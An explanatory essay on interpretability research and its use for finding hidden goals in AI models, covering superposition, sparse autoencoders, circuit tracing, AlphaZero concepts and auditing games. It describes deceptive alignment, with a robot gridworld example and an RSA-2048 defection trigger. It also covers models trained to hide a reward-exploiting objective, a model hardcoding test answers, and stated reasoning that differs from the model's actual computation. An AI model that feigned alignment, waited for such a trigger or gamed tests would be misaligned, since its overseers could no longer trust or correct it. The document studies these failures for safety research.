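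Olah also hoped that better tools would lead people to design AI systems by understanding why they work, instead of trying many variations and keeping whatever scores best. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood, and said that someone who has never seen an engineer analyse a bridge may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one. He acknowledged that deliberate design might make AI more powerful as well as safer, and saw the added power as a drawback. But he thought deliberate design was still far from competing with trial and error. His team had studied GoogLeNet at length and found a place where extra neurons might help it to recognise curved surfaces. Meanwhile, somebody else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

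A third use was to reward a network for how it reaches its answers, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. This seemed very inefficient to Dai, who compared it to writing a program by starting with random code and nudging it. The approach also carries the risk, which Olah and his colleagues had pointed out in 2018, that a network may learn to look good to the people inspecting it.

Olah's most ambitious idea was "microscope AI". People would train a model to predict things and never let it act. They would look inside it to learn what it had learned, instead of using its outputs. With Google Translate, for example, they would study the knowledge of languages that the system must contain. Olah agreed that microscopes would probably not compete with systems that act, so he mostly put his hopes in the other uses. Filan proposed go as a test. Players had learned a good deal from strong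 programs by studying their moves and their estimates of who was winning, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about go from the programs' internals. He was not sure whether this was because few people had tried.

### Models that deceive their inspectors

Hubinger wrote that a second chance could help a lot as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, as deceptive alignment might lead it to do. He and four co-authors had introduced the term "deceptive alignment" a few months earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

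Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues were concerned with models that search for ways to achieve a goal. Training selects such a model for its behavior, so its goal may not be the one its designers intended. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the designers reward a model when the lamp is on. A model whose goal is to have the lamp on will behave identically to one whose goal is to press the button, so training could select either, which is the same problem as with the tank photographs.

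Deceptive alignment is worse, because the model knows what its designers want and complies to serve its own goal. In the paper's example, a robot starts in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will run five times, and the first two runs are training. If it makes a mistake in a training run, the designers' procedure changes its goal to A. After the second run, the robot no longer changes. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the robot knows all this.

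| The robot's plan | Runs 1 and 2 (training) | Runs 3 to 5 (in use) | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, then A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Behave until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

More generally, if the system runs $D$ times after training, pretending earns it $D$ visits to B, while honesty earns it one. A widely used system might run millions of times, so the incentive to pretend could be very large. The robot would behave perfectly in training, and no number of training runs would reveal that it was pretending.

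Hubinger and colleagues argued that three conditions are necessary for deceptive alignment. The model must care about what happens after its weights next change, or it has no reason to protect its goal. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, or it has no reason to delay pursuing its own goal. This expectation can be mistaken, and a model that wrongly believed training had ended could reveal its actual goal. They did not claim that the conditions were likely to hold, and described deceptive alignment as hypothetical and their analysis as speculative.

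Once a model is fully deceptive, more training may not help. Training changes a goal by changing weights that affect the model's behaviour, but if a model always does what its designers want, its goal has almost no effect on its behaviour in training and could stay much the same. If the model slips up, the correction might improve its planning rather than its goal, and it would then make fewer detectable mistakes. But watching for a chance to defect takes computation that an honest model can use for its task, so training puts some pressure on the model to be honest. Hubinger and colleagues did not know how large this effect would be, and thought it might be small for complex tasks.

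A model could also behave well until it received a signal that no tester can fake. Filan's 2020 post *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* gave the prime factors of RSA-2048 as an example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. Finding them is extremely hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Designers in 2020 did not know the primes, so they could not include them in any simulation, but a system in use might one day come across them. A model that behaved well until then would pass every possible test, so only inspection could expose it beforehand.

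Hubinger's condition matters so much because Olah's favourite use of interpretability might not apply to the fault that worried alignment researchers most. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* raises a related concern that, when inspection is used during training, whatever searches for problems may have to be better at finding them than the model is at hiding them. If people need another trained system to do the searching, they may have the same problem with that system.

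The condition may be stricter than necessary, though. A model can fool a tester just by producing the right outputs, but it can fool someone who reads its weights only if the weights that would reveal the problem look harmless, and a model doesn't choose its own weights. It would have to influence its own training, or training would have to favour disguised weights by accident. The second is most likely if people retrain a network whenever they find dangerous reasoning in it, as Christiano had warned. Using the tools only to check a finished model avoids much of that pressure, but developers who keep discarding models until one passes are also selecting for weights that look harmless.

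Hubinger thought that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost. He preferred to prevent training from producing a deceptive model. Model diffing, a technique that Olah's team was developing, might help. It compares the concepts in two models, so an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training, ideally starting before the model can deceive anyone.

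### What it would cost

Filan wanted understanding to act as a filter on whatever AI people built, and did not favour any particular plan for building an aligned one. Developers would examine a system before they used it and decide whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He assumed they would not release a system that failed the check, since catastrophes are bad for them too. The check had to rely on facts about the system's structure, because the system may already be dangerous by the time anyone can judge its performance. He wanted what he called mechanistic transparency, which means understanding the system's internal workings well enough to say what it would do on any input.

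Shah agreed that people should do more of this research, but he didn't believe in the filter. He thought that mechanistic transparency would be incredibly difficult, and that the difficulty would grow at least in proportion to a model's size and probably faster. If effort is proportional to size, a model 1,000 times larger takes 1,000 times the effort. If effort rises as size to the power 1.5, it takes

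$$1{,}000^{1.5}\approx 31{,}600$$

times as much. Effort could grow this quickly because parts interact. A network of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs of units that might affect each other. If the units form 100 separate modules of 100, and only whole modules interact, there are about half a million pairs to consider. Filan was researching how to make networks modular and how to find the modules, which he thought was going reasonably well.

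Even if that research succeeded completely, Shah wrote, a system understood in this way might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one, which seemed prohibitive to him. Filan agreed that this was probably too expensive, but thought the figure was too high if it came from the work on image networks, because researchers had learned a lot from that work about what to look for. Shah answered that he had made the number up, and that an estimate based on existing work would be far higher. Training a classifier on ImageNet cost about $50. He guessed that understanding one image classifier had taken about ten years of work, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. He acknowledged that including the cost of collecting data would lower the ratio, perhaps by a factor of ten. Filan's point about experience still applies to these figures, since they describe a first attempt.

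Training also gets more expensive as networks grow. Filan cited measurements of language models in which error falls as $C^{-0.05}$ when the amount of computation, $C$, is the only limit, and as $N^{-0.08}$ when the number of weights, $N$, is. Setting these equal gives

$$C\propto N^{0.08/0.05}=N^{1.6}.$$

Filan was not sure about equating them, but Shah thought the result was a reasonable estimate. Combining it with Shah's figures gives a rough idea of the stakes.

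| | Today's classifier | 1,000 times larger, effort proportional to size | 1,000 times larger, effort rising as size to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work | 10 | 10,000 | 316,000 |
| Cost of understanding | $2.5 million | $2.5 billion | $79 billion |
| Cost of training | $50 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Understanding ÷ training | 50,000 | about 800 | about 25,000 |

The ratio falls in both cases, so growth alone does not make inspection hopeless. But it starts so high that it stays well above the factor of 100 that Shah already considered prohibitive. These results depend most on the assumption that people do the work by hand. If they can automate most of it, the last two columns are of little use. In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan also doubted that the manual method would scale. He was discussing the first results on circuits, which Olah's team had obtained by inspecting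 neurons and weights themselves.

Filan argued that nobody would have to understand every neuron. He compared networks to laptops, whose makers understand the main components and how they fit together, although no single employee knows everything. Shah agreed about laptops but said that people had designed them to be understandable, while a trained network is more like a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had made one. He also expected any simplified description of a module to leave out details that sometimes matter. Filan suggested retraining the module until it matched the description. Shah replied that if the description ran fast enough, one could then use it instead of the module, but he guessed that no description would be good enough.

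Filan conceded that nobody knew whether neural networks could be made transparent. The time it takes to extract some of the information that inspectors need might grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size, in which case even the last column of the table is optimistic. He thought the approach was worth trying anyway, because few people had seriously tried it, so there was little evidence that it was impossible.

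Shah saw less demanding uses for the same research. People could train a small model that they expected to be deceptive, read it completely and show others that it was deceptive. This would be more convincing than an example of deceptive behaviour, which a sceptic could dismiss as a strange bug. They could also train small models in a particular environment and check whether that environment led to a forbidden kind of thinking. Nobody would then have to read the largest model, but the results would apply to it only if the same training produced the same kind of thinking at both sizes.

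## Since 2020: tangled features, larger models and unfamiliar concepts

When Shah and Filan argued about how much effort it would take to understand a network, the main evidence came from a handful of image classifiers. In 2020 Olah's team published its first detailed accounts of circuits in one of these, GoogLeNet, including a circuit that detects cars. The car unit gets its strongest input from units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Anyone can read the weights and see that their layout is sensible. Windows count in favour of a car in the upper part of the unit's patch of the image and against it in the lower part, and wheels do the reverse.

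The next layer of the network spread the car feature over several units that mainly detected dogs, rather than having a separate unit for cars. Olah's team suggested that this saves neurons, and that it does little harm because a patch of a photograph rarely contains both a car and a dog. That would explain the unit that responded to cats' faces and car bodies.

Language models turned out to have far more of these mixed units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons in large language models seem rarely to correspond to a single clean feature, whereas many neurons in the early layers of GoogLeNet do. Inspecting neurons one at a time, as Olah's team had done, would therefore not work on language models, which by then mattered most.

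### When a network overlaps its features

Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions in the network's activations. To find out when this happens, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on invented data, so that they knew exactly which features existed. Each example was a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature was 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list $x$ into a smaller number of neurons, $h$, and then reconstruct it:

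$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\max\big(0,\;W^{T}h+b\big)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction the network gives to feature $i$, $b$ is a list of constants, and the maximum is the usual threshold that turns negative numbers into 0. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

With five features and two neurons, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network gave one neuron's worth of space to each of the two most important features and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

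An even smaller case shows why. Take one neuron and two equally important features, each present with probability $p=1-S$. The network can store one feature and always guess the average for the other. Or it can store the first as a positive activation and the second as a negative one, which reconstructs either perfectly when it occurs alone but fails when they occur together, because they partly cancel. The average errors are

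$$\text{one feature ignored: } \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4},\qquad\qquad \text{both stored: } \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

Storing both features is better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, the error is about a ninth of what it would be if the network ignored one of them. If both are always present, the error is four times larger.

Overlap also needs the threshold. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result to show that training in effect minimises

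$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. A network without a threshold never gains from representing more features than it has neurons. Adding a threshold removes the error caused by a negative overlap, as long as only one feature is present. So features overlap when they are rare enough and the network has some way to filter out the interference.

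These experiments showed that superposition happens in trained networks, which had only been a guess in 2019, and that a small network can do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on features stored this way. But the researchers had chosen data with many rare features because they believed the real world is like that, and they wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which used similar toy models, found that networks represented the more frequent features better, and that most features were either almost fully represented or hardly at all. It also found that weight decay, a standard setting that keeps weights small, was a good way to change the amount of overlap. This suggests that people might be able to train networks with less superposition, though the networks would presumably have to be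 larger or give up some features.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

If a network is storing many features in few neurons, people could try to recover the features by working backwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. It takes the activations $a$ from one layer of the original model and rewrites them using a long list of learned directions $d_i$, only a few of which it may use at once:

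$$f_i=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot a+c_i),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+c$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and training also sets the numbers in $e_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $c$. The usual objective is

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Some versions limit the number of active features instead. A larger $\lambda$ produces shorter descriptions, which are easier to read but less accurate. The method closely resembles the sparse coding that Arora and colleagues used to split word vectors into meanings.

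This objective doesn't measure what the model does with its activations. It rewards a short, accurate description of them, and researchers hope that the features in the description are the ones the model uses. This can go wrong in several ways.

The penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has true strength $s$, the autoencoder's estimate $f$ minimises $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives $f=s-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, a feature of strength 1 is estimated as 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 as 0. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem by detecting which features are present separately from estimating their strength, and penalising only the detection.

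The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong features. Suppose a driving network has two perpendicular directions, one for concrete barriers and one for missing grass, and the two usually occur together at strength 1. Listing them separately incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single feature pointing halfway between them describes the same activations with a penalty of only $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. If the list has room, the autoencoder will tend to learn this combined "bridge" feature, although the original network may steer using missing grass alone.

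Whatever the list leaves out remains in the reconstruction error. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for a hidden goal, because omitting a feature that is active on one input in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, so training puts almost no pressure on the list to include it.

People can measure the failure directly only when they know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Synthetic data may be harder or easier to analyze than a real model's activations, so the result doesn't establish what share of a language model's features researchers have found. It shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features in its data.

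The hopeful researchers of 2019 were right about the cause of tangled features. Polysemantic neurons result at least partly from overlapping directions, and researchers can often extract interpretable ones. They have been less successful at finding all of them. Someone who looks for a particular feature may well find it, but no list of features is complete enough to show that one is absent.

### From small language models to Claude

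In 2023 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break up a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, which left open whether the method would work on a large model. In 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model in everyday use, and produced lists of up to about 34 million features. One of them was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed that feature at a high value, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour as well as matching a pattern in the text.

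This was a success for people who had expected the work on images to carry over. Sceptics had named language and size as two reasons it might not. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was also enthusiastic, and in an early progress update it listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

A year later the same team was much less hopeful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. They cared most about requests unlike the training examples, because a detector that relies on the wrong cue fails on those, as the tank network did on the Pentagon's photos. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are about the simplest tool there is. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.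 The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of classification tasks. Probes built on autoencoder features sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods could also expose misleading correlations and poor-quality data about as well, though this had at first seemed to be a strength of the autoencoder probes.

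One critic replied that such experiments test a different idea, that a classifier generalises better if it depends on a few sensible concepts, and that the failure of this idea would be little evidence against sparse autoencoders. The objection has some merit, because a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, whereas the main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might find something nobody thought to label. A contest on labelled data cannot measure that. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, also allowed that some future version might be useful. Still, if the features were close to the ones the model really uses, they should have helped at least somewhat, and mostly they did not.

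### Tracing a computation

A list of features does not show how a model gets from one to the next. To trace those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, built a partial copy of a language model that is easier to follow. They replaced its neurons with a "cross-layer transcoder", which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the neurons in a layer and the layers after it, instead of reconstructing its own input. For each prompt, they also froze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Each feature's effect on later features is then a simple multiplication, so they could draw a graph of which features led to which, ending in the model's next word. They developed the method on an 18-layer model.

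Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word were active before it began the line ending in that word. Claude used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison (2025) pointed out in a summary. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's own account, described a case in which Claude started from the number a calculation was supposed to produce and worked out steps leading to it. The steps it wrote were not how it reached its answer, which matters for proposals like Dewey's, in which people approve a system's reasoning one step at a time.

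Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the method, reports that the largest replacement model picked the same next word as the original on only half of the prompts. Researchers can correct the difference for any given prompt by adding back what the transcoder missed, but the added part is unexplained.

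In 2019, Goh defined a faithful translation as one that people could swap for the original network without losing accuracy. The replacement model does not yet meet this standard, and meeting it would not be enough to rule out a hidden goal.

Even a replacement that always gave the right word might reach it by different steps from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model that computes simple logical functions and whose true circuit is known. The transcoder sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" by going from "webs" to "spider" and from "spider" to "8". A transcoder might describe this as "webs" and "legs" leading straight to "8", which gives the right answer but omits the "spider" step. The penalty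 on active features encourages this because omitting the middle step makes the description shorter. There were early signs of the same problem in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a simpler approach that does not need a learned list of features. A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. The last list determines which token comes next. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at layer $\ell$ would alter the final list, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

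$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for the token in position $t$. Multiplying these activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The few highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations tend, on average, to make the model use at some point, even if it never uses them in this text.

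This is a gradient method, like a saliency map, and a plausible list of words could mislead people just as easily as an outline of a bird. So Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words affected the model's answers. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared among the top words in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts that need an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

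Arithmetic gave an especially clear result. For $(4+17)\times2+7$, the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

The readable part of the model is small. Combinations of up to about 25 of these word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but the readable part had most of the effect on this kind of reasoning. The researchers also used another method to find the direction for a middle step, then split it into a readable component and a remainder. Swapping only the readable component changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. When they also prevented the remainder from altering the readable part in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer on only 6%. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares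 the readable part to the small share of brain activity that a person notices and can describe and reason about.

The comparison also suggests where the method fails. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, a model broke lines at the right width with no number in the readable part, and changing the numbers there made no difference. It used the readable part only when asked for the number or for something that depended on it.

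A harmful habit could presumably become just as automatic. Gurnee and colleagues give this possibility as one reason for not claiming that watching the readable part is enough to monitor a model. Their other reasons are limits of the method. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it does not show how the concepts fit together. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise. Even in later layers some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether this is an error in the method or something in the model that they don't recognise.

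Still, this method comes closer than earlier ones to what Christiano wanted from informed oversight, because it shows some of the facts a model is using. The swaps also worked better on the two larger models than on the smallest, which is mild evidence against the idea that models get steadily harder to read as they grow, but three models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

### What automation does to the cost

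Shah guessed in 2020 that understanding one image classifier had taken ten years of work. Labelling 34 million features by hand, at a minute each, would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 280 years. At Shah's salary figure of $250,000, this would cost about $70 million. That is a lot of money, but relative to the cost of training the largest models, it is far below the factor of 50,000 that he calculated for the classifier.

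It is also avoidable. Researchers commonly have a language model label each feature from the passages that activate it most. The word lists that Gurnee and colleagues use need even less work, because each direction comes with its own word, and producing a list takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Automation therefore removes most of the labelling effort that Shah was worried about.

A label written this way has the same weakness as a unit's top photographs, because many different features could share the same top examples. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a list of 34 million would contain 340,000 errors. Checking a thousand labels at random would give a fair idea of the error rate, but would be very unlikely to catch the one wrong label that matters. Tools that describe activations in whole sentences can express more than a single word can, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that the sentences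 may include made-up claims. People could ask a more capable model to do the checking, but they would again have to decide whether to trust the model doing the inspection.

Automated labels also do little to help with the harder job of working out how features interact. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work and, at the reported success rate, produce about 250 satisfying explanations. A popular model handles far more than a thousand prompts every second. An automatic tracing tool would help, but until the graphs are more faithful, it would mostly produce more graphs of uncertain value.

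So Filan and Shah's doubts about doing this by hand were justified, and nobody now proposes to read a large model neuron by neuron. The prediction that nothing would carry over from image classifiers to large language models held up less well. People can find meaningful features in production models, change them and predict some of the effects, which would have surprised many sceptics in 2019. But Anthropic wrote in the same account that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Olah had hoped for something like a complete program that people could read, and none exists for any production model. He and his critics overestimated how much of an obstacle cost would be and underestimated the problem of accuracy.

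### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A model that is practical to inspect might still use concepts that people lack. Filan had suggested testing whether anyone could learn something new about go by looking inside a go program. The closest test to this used chess and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself.

An earlier study had found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, but it mostly looked for concepts that people already had names for, so it revealed little about unfamiliar ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for those unfamiliar concepts.

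AlphaZero picks a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separated them at every step:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and rejected lines. They chose directions that satisfied this condition and had few non-zero entries, assuming that a concept should be simple. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, so that any concept they found would be fairly advanced.

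They then kept only the candidate concepts that they could teach to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which taught it the concept more slowly. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 in every thousand candidates passed both filters.

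Four of the world's best players then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles based on each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

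| Player (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of 12 | 42% of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% of 12 | 58% of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% of 12 | 42% of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% of 16 | 44% of 16 | 1 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set may have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. They also describe no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. This omission is significant because the players might just have got used to AlphaZero's style, and the researchers had run that same control when the student was a program.

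The players' comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In one position, a player developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The player had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, but immediately understood the idea when shown it and then solved two of the four new ones. The lesson on another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not work. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards.

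None of this required an idea that people could not grasp, since provoking pawn weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in which considerations it gives weight to in a given position, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. This evidence fits Olah's guess, that people could understand a superhuman player's concepts if they worked at it, better than the fear that such concepts would be completely alien.

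However, the study was not designed to find concepts that people cannot learn. It kept only concepts that another program could learn quickly from examples, and it searched only for those that correspond to a single direction, so stranger concepts would have been excluded early. It also chose students who were more likely than almost anyone else to understand. Elhage and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might well rely on chemical structure that nobody initially understands.

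The grandmasters also learned to use the concepts without being given definitions. Schut and colleagues chose puzzles so that they wouldn't need a shared language. That is fine for improving at chess, where a player can test a move by playing on. But an overseer judging whether a plan is safe would need to know what the concept meant before anyone acted on the plan. Filan had warned that a network's concepts might be easy to understand but very hard to find, and in chess, at least, finding them took much more work than teaching them.

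## Since 2020: finding planted faults and hidden goals

In 2019 alignment researchers worried more about a model that behaves well because it detects that people are checking than about a system like AlphaZero, which had no incentive to hide its ideas from the grandmasters. Nobody can collect such deceptive models to practise on, since one that hides its faults successfully looks like any other model. Researchers therefore plant faults in models and test whether other people can find them, as Olah's team did in its auditing game.

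### A language model with a secret

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic played the game with a language model. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained their model to exploit them, so that it pursued high scores even where these had nothing to do with a good answer. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Like Yudkowsky's cube-solving program with the hidden transmitter, the model did its normal job while serving an aim its users didn't know about.

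*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools, reports that four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. The teams had different kinds of access, and only some could use sparse autoencoders. Auditors also ran behavioural tests and searched the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

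Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the internal tools more credit in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The winning team had a sparse autoencoder, and its member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. That suggests the auditor's skill or luck mattered too. Four teams are too few to show how much the internal tools contributed, but the only team that clearly failed lacked data.

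This matters because the researchers had planted the objective partly through documents that described it, so an auditor who found those documents was close to identifying the objective. If a model developed a hidden goal by itself, as in deceptive alignment, its training data would probably contain no description of that goal.

### Letting AI systems play the auditor

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) avoided this problem by giving the same model to AI agents, which could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent found signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. Carter and colleagues had worked the same way with the baseball and the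 shark, forming a guess from the network's internals and testing it against the network's behaviour.

A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the figure to 42%. For comparison, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is

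$$1-(1-0.13)^4\approx 43\%.$$

So pooling many agents worked about as well as making four attempts and having someone who knows the answer pick the right one, though nobody knows the answer in an audit of a real model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning the game. It also warned that it had developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

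Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, slightly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

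| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model generates in the user's place, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
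| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only changed the model's inputs and read its outputs. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more thorough training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. The results on these models are probably a better guide to how the tools would perform on a model that is trying to hide something.

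It may seem odd that extra information can make an auditor worse. Honesty steering shows how this happens. Researchers record a layer's activations $a$ on pairs of honest and dishonest responses, average the difference, and add some multiple $\alpha$ of it while the model is answering:

$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[a(\text{honest})-a(\text{dishonest})\big],\qquad a'=a+\alpha v.$$

The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted its time on these false leads.

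In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features about regulation and governance did give the agent the right idea, and it succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. Two of the tools that needed no access to the model's internals reached 15 successes.

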